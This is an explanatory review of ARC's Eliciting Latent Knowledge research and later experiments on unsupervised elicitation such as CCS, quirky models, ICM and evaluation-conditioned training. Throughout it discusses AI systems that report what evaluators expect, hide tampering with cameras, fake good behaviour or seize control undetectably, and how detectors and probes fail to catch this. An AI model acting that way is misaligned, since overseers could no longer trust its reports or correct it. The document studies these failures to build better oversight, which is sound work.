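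As part of the same advice, Christiano and colleagues would apply the strongest consistency checks they could find across different inputs. They would also ask questions that are easy for anyone who knows what happened and as hard as possible for a reporter that has to reconstruct it. They had no general recipe for producing these checks or questions and would have relied on highly skilled labellers.

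### From consistency to the reasons for it

Consistency could help to build the reporter as well as test it. Suppose the predictor describes the world in terms of quarks, and nobody can write down which arrangements count as a diamond. People still know that diamonds are rare, hard and sparkly and come from the Earth's mantle. Christiano and colleagues suggest learning a family of possible definitions and then searching it for one that agrees with those facts. A few facts might be enough to identify the right definition, and the rest would then confirm it. This could make translation much shorter to describe, which would help in cases where training favors the human simulator because it is simpler. But the family has to exclude the human simulator, or the search will return it, and ARC did not know whether such a family exists.

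The approach that probably excited ARC most was to look at why a reporter's answers are consistent. Suppose a person expects a diamond that is in the room after ten minutes to still be there after eleven. The direct translator meets this expectation because the predictor has internal structure that links the two moments, perhaps just two strongly connected neurons. The human simulator meets it largely because it searches for a story a person would accept. This difference will usually reveal a dishonest reporter that has learned to look consistent, because its consistency depends on facts about the checks instead of facts about the predictor.

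Training could then favour reporters whose consistency has a short explanation, or one that depends on the predictor. A third option is to treat the explanation as evidence that the reporter matches the parts of the two models that refer to the same things. Developers would ask how much likelier the explanation is if this hypothesis is true than if the reporter is random, and accept the hypothesis if that ratio outweighed its low prior probability. A simulator's consistency would be weak evidence for the hypothesis, because the simulator's search for consistent stories already explains that consistency. ARC admitted that all this was vague and that it could not yet define what a reason is.

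In November 2022 Christiano developed the idea into a research programme in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. Developers would use clips without tampering to find the normal reason why the predictor forecasts a diamond on the pedestal. For each new plan, they would test whether that reason still accounted for the forecast. The test examines the causes of the predictor's forecasts rather than the reporter's answers, so the result doesn't depend on how convincing those answers are.

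It also requires a definition of a reason. Filan (2023), introducing an interview with Mark Xu, connects the programme with *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, a paper Xu co-wrote on how to make heuristic mathematical reasoning precise. ARC hoped this would lead to a mathematical definition of an anomaly. ARC's work on gliders, described earlier, belongs to the same programme.

Anomaly detection can be tested without the definition. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) trained detectors on a model's internal features to flag inputs that differed from those seen in training. The detectors worked well on some tasks but not on others. This is a useful test of anomaly detection, but not of ARC's formal version, because the detectors flag unusual features without explaining why the model behaves as it does.

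### Where the programme stands

David Matolcsi worked on ARC's theory from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very sceptical. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Matolcsi (2025) argued that some regularities have no deeper explanation, such as the word "Obama" following "Barack", so a method for finding explanations has to accept them as brute facts. But the method could then also accept as a brute fact that the model always behaves well when people ask it to, and a model that is only pretending would pass. Matolcsi saw no clear way to decide which regularities the method should accept without explanation.

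That year ARC also adopted a more concrete goal in *Competing with sampling*, which was to beat random sampling at understanding what neural networks output. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026), Michael Winer explains how ARC's approach differs from sampling, using the question of what share of the numbers below 2³⁰ have an even number of prime factors. A sampler checks some numbers and assumes the rest are similar. What ARC calls a mechanistic estimator starts by presuming that even and odd counts are equally common and that one number's result gives no information about another's. Each number it checks then changes the estimate only by that number's own tiny share. If the estimate turns out badly wrong, some structure should explain why, and the estimator needs to account for it.

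By this standard, a consistency check is a sampling method, because it examines a reporter's answers in some situations and relies on the other situations being similar. ARC now wants to avoid that assumption.

One of ARC's best results so far is a method that estimates the average output of simple networks with random weights more efficiently than sampling does. This is progress on estimation, but a network with random weights has no latent knowledge to elicit. Winer lists anomaly detection as an optional part of the agenda, mostly "on the back burner". Nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and he doesn't think anyone at ARC can spell out how it would work, though many of his colleagues remain optimistic. He still describes its original use as telling whether the world looks good because it is good or because someone hacked the cameras.

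Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, replied to Matolcsi that the plan had become bolder and easier to prove wrong. ARC now intends to explain everything about a purely computational system, including how much losing a queen lowers a chess program's chance of winning. It would accept brute facts only about the outside data on which a model trains, and it would prefer the simplest facts that suffice. "This model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so it would be a poor choice of brute fact. This answers the objection in principle, but ARC has yet to test the answer because it must first explain networks in purely computational settings.

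In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano wrote that ARC could not yet explain even the simplest networks, and that explaining those in AlgZoo, a collection of small models, would be a huge milestone. He added that a problem would remain even if ARC succeeded. An estimator could predict the chance that something would look badly wrong if people investigated, and that chance should jump when a model begins to seize control. But it would not jump if the model seized control in a way that no investigation could detect, which is the same problem as the hidden theft ARC had described nearly five years earlier. Solving it requires some way to refer to the causes of what people observe, and not only to the observations.

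### The forecasts

In the 2021 report, Christiano gave a 50% chance that a solution that works in the worst case is possible, and perhaps a 25% chance of major progress within a year that would change ARC's picture of the problem. ARC as a whole was optimistic that by the end of 2022 it would either be much closer to a solution or understand much better why the problem was difficult.

The outcome is hard to judge against these forecasts. ARC changed direction within the year, but the central notion of its new proposal still had no definition in 2026. That looks more like a new plan than the major progress Christiano had in mind, though a miss would be only weak evidence against the 25% forecast, since an event with that probability usually doesn't happen. The 50% forecast remains open because ARC has announced neither a worst-case solution nor a proof that none exists.

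In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. This isn't comparable to the earlier 50% figure, which had no deadline and concerned whether a solution exists, whoever finds it. He thinks it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but gives less than even odds that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. If the programme fails, he sees a significant chance that ARC will know within six to twelve months.

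## Do tests of unsupervised methods bear out ARC's doubts?

ARC supported its doubts with hypothetical scenarios rather than experiments. Within a year, other researchers were using real language models to test the bolder idea that consistency could reveal a model's knowledge without any labels. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS). Later critics and developers of rival methods keep returning to CCS.

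### A probe without labels

CCS turns each yes-no question into a contrast pair: the question answered "Yes", *x*⁺, and the same question answered "No", *x*⁻. The language model reads both texts, and the researchers record its activations, the numbers it computes internally. They subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" text and the average "No" activation from every "No" text, so that the answer word itself no longer separates the two groups. A probe, which is a small classifier that takes activations as input, then gives each text a probability *p* of being true. Training leaves the language model alone and adjusts the probe to minimise the average, over all questions, of

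[*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻))]² + min{*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻)}²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities sum to one. A probe could achieve that by assigning every statement a probability of one half, so the second term penalises the probe unless one of the two probabilities is near zero. The loss doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true". Burns and colleagues chose whichever reading gave the higher accuracy, though they also describe a way to choose without labels.

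"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested CCS on six models and ten datasets. It reported an average accuracy of 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for zero-shot answers, which a model gives when asked directly without worked examples. These averages leave out one of the six models, T0, because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. T0's direct answers beat CCS by 90.5% to 77.6%, and including it would cut the average gain from four percentage points to about one. A probe trained with correct labels reached 83.7%, so the activations held a good deal of information that CCS missed.

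In another test, closer to ELK, the researchers began the prompt with wrongly answered questions to induce the models to keep giving wrong answers. Most models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. CCS behaved as one would want a direct translator to behave, but the result comes from a single model, and any reader could spot the errors in the prompt.

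### Any labelling will do

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss does not single out knowledge. Take any assignment of yes and no to the questions, right or wrong. Let the probe give probability 1 to the assigned answer and 0 to the opposite one. Both terms of the loss are then zero. With two questions, "Are cats mammals?" and "Is 22 + 59 = 237?", there are four possible assignments:

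| Cats? | Sum? | *p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻) for cats | *p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻) for the sum | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No (both correct) | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| No | No | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| No | Yes | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |

With *n* questions there are 2ⁿ possible assignments of answers, and all of them have perfect loss. A second theorem shows that one can change an imperfect probe's answers to any others without changing its loss, provided the loss is symmetric between the two ends of the scale.

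ARC's cheating reporter had to do some computation to look consistent, whereas a probe here needs no extra computation to cheat, because the only check is that an answer and its negation disagree. But the theorems prove only that these bad probes exist. Training might never find them, and a simple probe might be unable to express most of them. Which probe training finds depends on what stands out in the activations, and Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments to find out what does.

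In the first, they gave Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. They trained CCS probes from 50 random starting points and tried two standard methods that find the main pattern in the activations without a consistency term. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance. Many CCS probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy.

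No real dataset looks like that, so the next experiment used an opinion. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then gave a randomly chosen verdict on the review as hers. The unsupervised probes predicted Alice's verdict accurately but failed on the review itself. A model fine-tuned to follow instructions showed the same pattern clearly only when Alice repeated her view several times.

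In the third experiment, the model had to infer Alice's opinion from worked examples. In them, she sorted texts by topic correctly, except that she always gave the wrong answer for companies because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would have given. These probes did well on the other topics, so they hadn't simply failed to learn the task. The two methods without a consistency term mostly gave the correct topic.

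A probe that reports Alice's view resembles ARC's human simulator, except that it reports what a character believes instead of what the labeller believes. The resemblance is weaker in the second experiment because, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, the probe may only be detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" appears twice. The third experiment has no such verbal cue, so it is the better evidence, even though the effect is smaller. Probes trained with labels worked well throughout, so the activations still contained the right answers.

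### Could researchers list the candidates?

Collin Burns had accepted from the start that CCS might find "what a human would say" instead of what a model believes. But Burns argued that a model would consistently represent only a few features that behave like truth. Researchers could find them one at a time by looking for a consistent feature uncorrelated with those already found. With eight candidates, knowing the answers to three well-chosen yes-no questions would be enough to pick one.

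Farquhar and colleagues think a model would have many features that could pass for the truth in a consistency test. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet, and each of those sets of beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. Neither side has counted these rival features. The experiments with Alice planted one in the prompt, so they don't show how many a model has without such a prompt.

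Even with a short list, ARC's original difficulty would remain. To tell the model's own view from that of well-informed people, developers would need questions that such people get wrong but to which the developers somehow know the answers. Old scientific mistakes might supply a few, but a feature that tracks what today's experts believe would also answer those correctly.

### Models trained to be wrong

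One way to get such questions is to train a model to make errors the experimenter has chosen. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned 96 models, one for each pairing of eight base models with twelve datasets. Each model answers correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and makes systematic errors when "Bob" appears. In the addition task, for instance, a model prompted with "Bob" accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

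In the hardest test, the researchers trained probes on Alice's easy questions and then used them on Bob's hard ones. They scored each probe by how much of the gap it recovered between a probe trained on Bob's wrong answers and one trained on Alice's right ones. The best method that used labels recovered 75%, and CCS recovered 54%. When the researchers trained CCS on all the data, including Bob's, its score fell to 15%. Its inventors intended it to be trained this way, because a method that needs no labels should be able to learn from questions nobody can label. The score probably fell because, on mixed data, what the model is about to say is another consistent feature that CCS can find, and it differs from the truth on Bob's questions.

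CCS was also sensitive to prompt wording. On one model, Mistral 7B, its score fell from 67% to about zero when the wording of the prompts varied, then rose to 52% when every prompt ended with the same question about factual correctness.

The labelled result is encouraging for ELK as a whole, because the models still represented the right answer while giving the wrong one, and a probe trained without any examples involving Bob could recover it. It is less clear that this would carry over to the SmartVault. Mallen and colleagues used a small amount of fine-tuning to teach Bob's errors to models that already had the relevant knowledge in human terms, so the probe had little ontology mismatch to overcome.

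### Labels that predict one another

The strongest results for unsupervised methods come from Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. Their algorithm, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), searches for a whole set of labels that scores well on

*U* = α × *P* − *I*

*P* measures mutual predictability. The algorithm hides each label in turn, shows the model all the other labelled examples, and adds up the log probabilities the model gives to the hidden labels. *I* counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same problem both marked correct, and α sets the balance between the two. The search starts from about eight random labels, then adds or revises one at a time and repairs contradictions. It keeps every change that raises the score and occasionally one that lowers it. The developers can then fine-tune the model on the finished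 labels.

The table gives test accuracy in per cent:

| Task | ICM | CCS | Training on supplied labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? | 77.0 | 67.0 | 78.1 (correct labels) |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 90.9 | 63.0 | 92.0 (correct labels) |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0 | 53.0 | 65.5 (crowd workers' labels) |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7 | not reported | 80.5 (bloggers' own statements) |

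On the last task, five human annotators scored only 60%. Wen and colleagues also used a version of ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, Anthropic's language model. On average, the assistant matched a counterpart trained on production-quality human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code.

Logical consistency contributed rather little to ICM's success, most of which Wen and colleagues credit to mutual predictability. Without logical consistency, results on the misconceptions task got only moderately worse. It was crucial for comparing replies, but mainly because it stopped the search from giving every example the same label. ICM also has an advantage over CCS because the model reads the claim it is judging, so its understanding of a word like "harmless" helps determine what each label means.

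That dependence on the model's existing concepts also limits ICM. The researchers built a task in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, but told the model only to pick the better poem. ICM did no better than chance. The researchers designed the task to be impossible, since no method without labels could have guessed such a private preference. The result does confirm that ICM finds the concept a model associates with the question, even if the person asking had a different one in mind.

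These results refute a cruder pessimism than ARC's, the view that a model trained on human text can only repeat what ordinary people would say. On the misconceptions task, ICM's labels mostly matched the facts rather than popular belief, and on the blog posts it scored about 20 points higher than the annotators. A reporter that simulated those annotators would have scored about 60%.

But ARC's bad reporter simulates the best-informed people available, with their AI assistants. In all four tasks, somebody already knew the answers, so the researchers could score the results. On the maths and the misconceptions, a reporter that simulated a person who had looked up the facts would have done as well as an honest one. The score *U* also doesn't obviously favour honesty on the hidden theft. "The diamond is safe" and "a careful person would conclude that the diamond is safe" both give labels that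 are free of contradictions and easy to predict from one another. The second may even give labels that are easier to predict for a model that learned from human writing. ICM might still pick the first, but no experiment has tested this.

### When something else stands out more

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) took up several of the same questions in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They built datasets in which another feature is more prominent than truth. They tested CCS and other probes, along with a method related to ICM that needs less compute, in which the model labels examples, is given its own labels, and labels again. Earlier work had found this method's labels about as accurate as ICM's when used in prompts. They did not test ICM itself, so the results bear on it only indirectly.

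In one dataset, the methods had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a maths problem while a character in the prompt endorsed one of them at random. The endorsement lowered most methods' accuracy by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution changed most results by less than five points, and a change of tense changed most by less than two. This fits the idea that a distracting feature does more damage when it is more prominent in the model.

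The results on political statements are more worrying because nobody had to plant a distracting feature. Each statement had one label for factual correctness and an unrelated one for political leaning. Every method tracked leaning when the question was about leaning, and nearly all still tracked it more closely than correctness when the question changed to correctness. The exception was a family of ensembles that combined many probes, and these helped in only some of the other tests.

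Another challenge resembles the SmartVault more than the researchers' own framing suggests, because a vault that mostly works will produce mostly accurate footage, and thefts will be rare in any unlabelled data. Canavan and colleagues trained probes on sequences of computer commands, 99% or 100% of which were safe, then tested whether the probes ranked malicious sequences below safe ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, no method that learned from those commands scored above 0.75. A probe trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger scored 0.87 on the bigger of two models and 0.67 on the smaller.

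So a few labels on an easy, unrelated task worked better than a large unlabelled sample of the target task, at least on the bigger model. Easy labels didn't always work, since the same kind of probe also tracked political leaning. All these tests used Llama 3.1 models from 2024. Truth may stand out more in stronger models, but a developer would have trouble checking this. Canavan and colleagues warn that where people have no correct answers to compare against, an unsupervised method can fail unnoticed until it does serious harm.

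### A proof about feedback

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, June 2026) returns from experiments to theory. It represents the world as a graph of variables linked by cause and effect, with extra nodes for the AI's answer and its reward. A variable is observable to a person or system if it feeds directly into their decision, and latent otherwise. For ELK, the paper uses "latent" to mean latent to whoever asks the question, whereas ARC uses it to mean what the model leaves unstated.

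An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one that the AI's own model of the world makes most probable. A referee who trusts reliable linesmen and repeats their one mistaken call is honest without being truthful. If an infallible video review later rewards the referee for every correct call, the referee still does best by making whichever call seems most likely to be right, so rewarding truth encourages honesty. If an AI is capable enough and its observations determine the answer, the honest policies and the truthful ones are the same.

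If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the AI can learn to predict, every AI that earns the maximum reward is an "evaluation simulator", a generalised version of the human simulator. Random mistakes that nobody can predict may not have this effect. The main theorem concerns an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. In that case, an AI that says what is true and an AI that says what the evaluator will think earn the same reward throughout training, so a training strategy that doesn't favour one equally capable AI over another may produce either.

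This is a formal version of the SmartVault problem, but the theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It establishes what "may" happen without showing how likely it is, so training could still produce the honest AI nearly always. The theorem also covers only strategies that select an AI by its behaviour, with no other criterion for choosing among those that behave well. ARC's penalties were attempts to add such a criterion by looking inside the model, and CCS also uses activations, so the theorem rules out neither approach.

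Friedl and colleagues also assume that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables, which removes ontology mismatch. Their result shows that good behaviour in training does not guarantee honesty even when translating between the AI's description and the developers' is trivial. In that setting, though, a simple penalty on complexity might well be enough to favour the honest AI, whereas ARC's harder cases are those where such a penalty is not enough.

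### Training across grades of oversight

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, August 2026) revives something close to the evaluator extrapolation that ARC had rejected. Each training example includes a description of the evaluator who judged it. In use, the model receives a description of a better evaluator than any in its training examples.

The first experiment fine-tuned a small Llama model on political articles written from four slanted editorial positions, each labelled with its position, and then asked for articles under the label "unbiased". These articles scored 64.8% for even-handedness, against 49.8% when the training articles had no labels and 49.4% when the labels were shuffled at random. The original model, given the same instruction but no slanted training, scored 82.0%, so the labels prevented a little under half of the drop. A language model did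 the grading, and a related model had written the training articles, which may have inflated the result.

In the second experiment, a model checked a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem. The reward for agreeing with a wrong answer varied with the evaluator's "suggestibility", which a label in the prompt gave as a percentage. Training used suggestibilities from 33% to 100%, and the test used 0%. The model endorsed wrong answers 21.6% of the time on average, compared with 47.9% without labels. It learned to use the label in six of the nine training runs and stayed about as sycophantic as before in the other three.

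Harris and colleagues raise nearly the same worry as ARC, that a model will discount a description it finds implausible. They expect the model to take such descriptions somewhat seriously, because even a hypothetical label carries information about how evaluation works, but they are uncertain.

Their experiments barely test this point. The model already understood the ordinary word "unbiased" before training began. In the arithmetic task, the reward formula gave a higher reward for the truth than for agreement whenever suggestibility was below about 67%, which covers half of the training range. The model was extending a pattern in which some evaluators had already rewarded the right answer, whereas in the hidden theft case every evaluator in the training data would have rewarded the wrong one.
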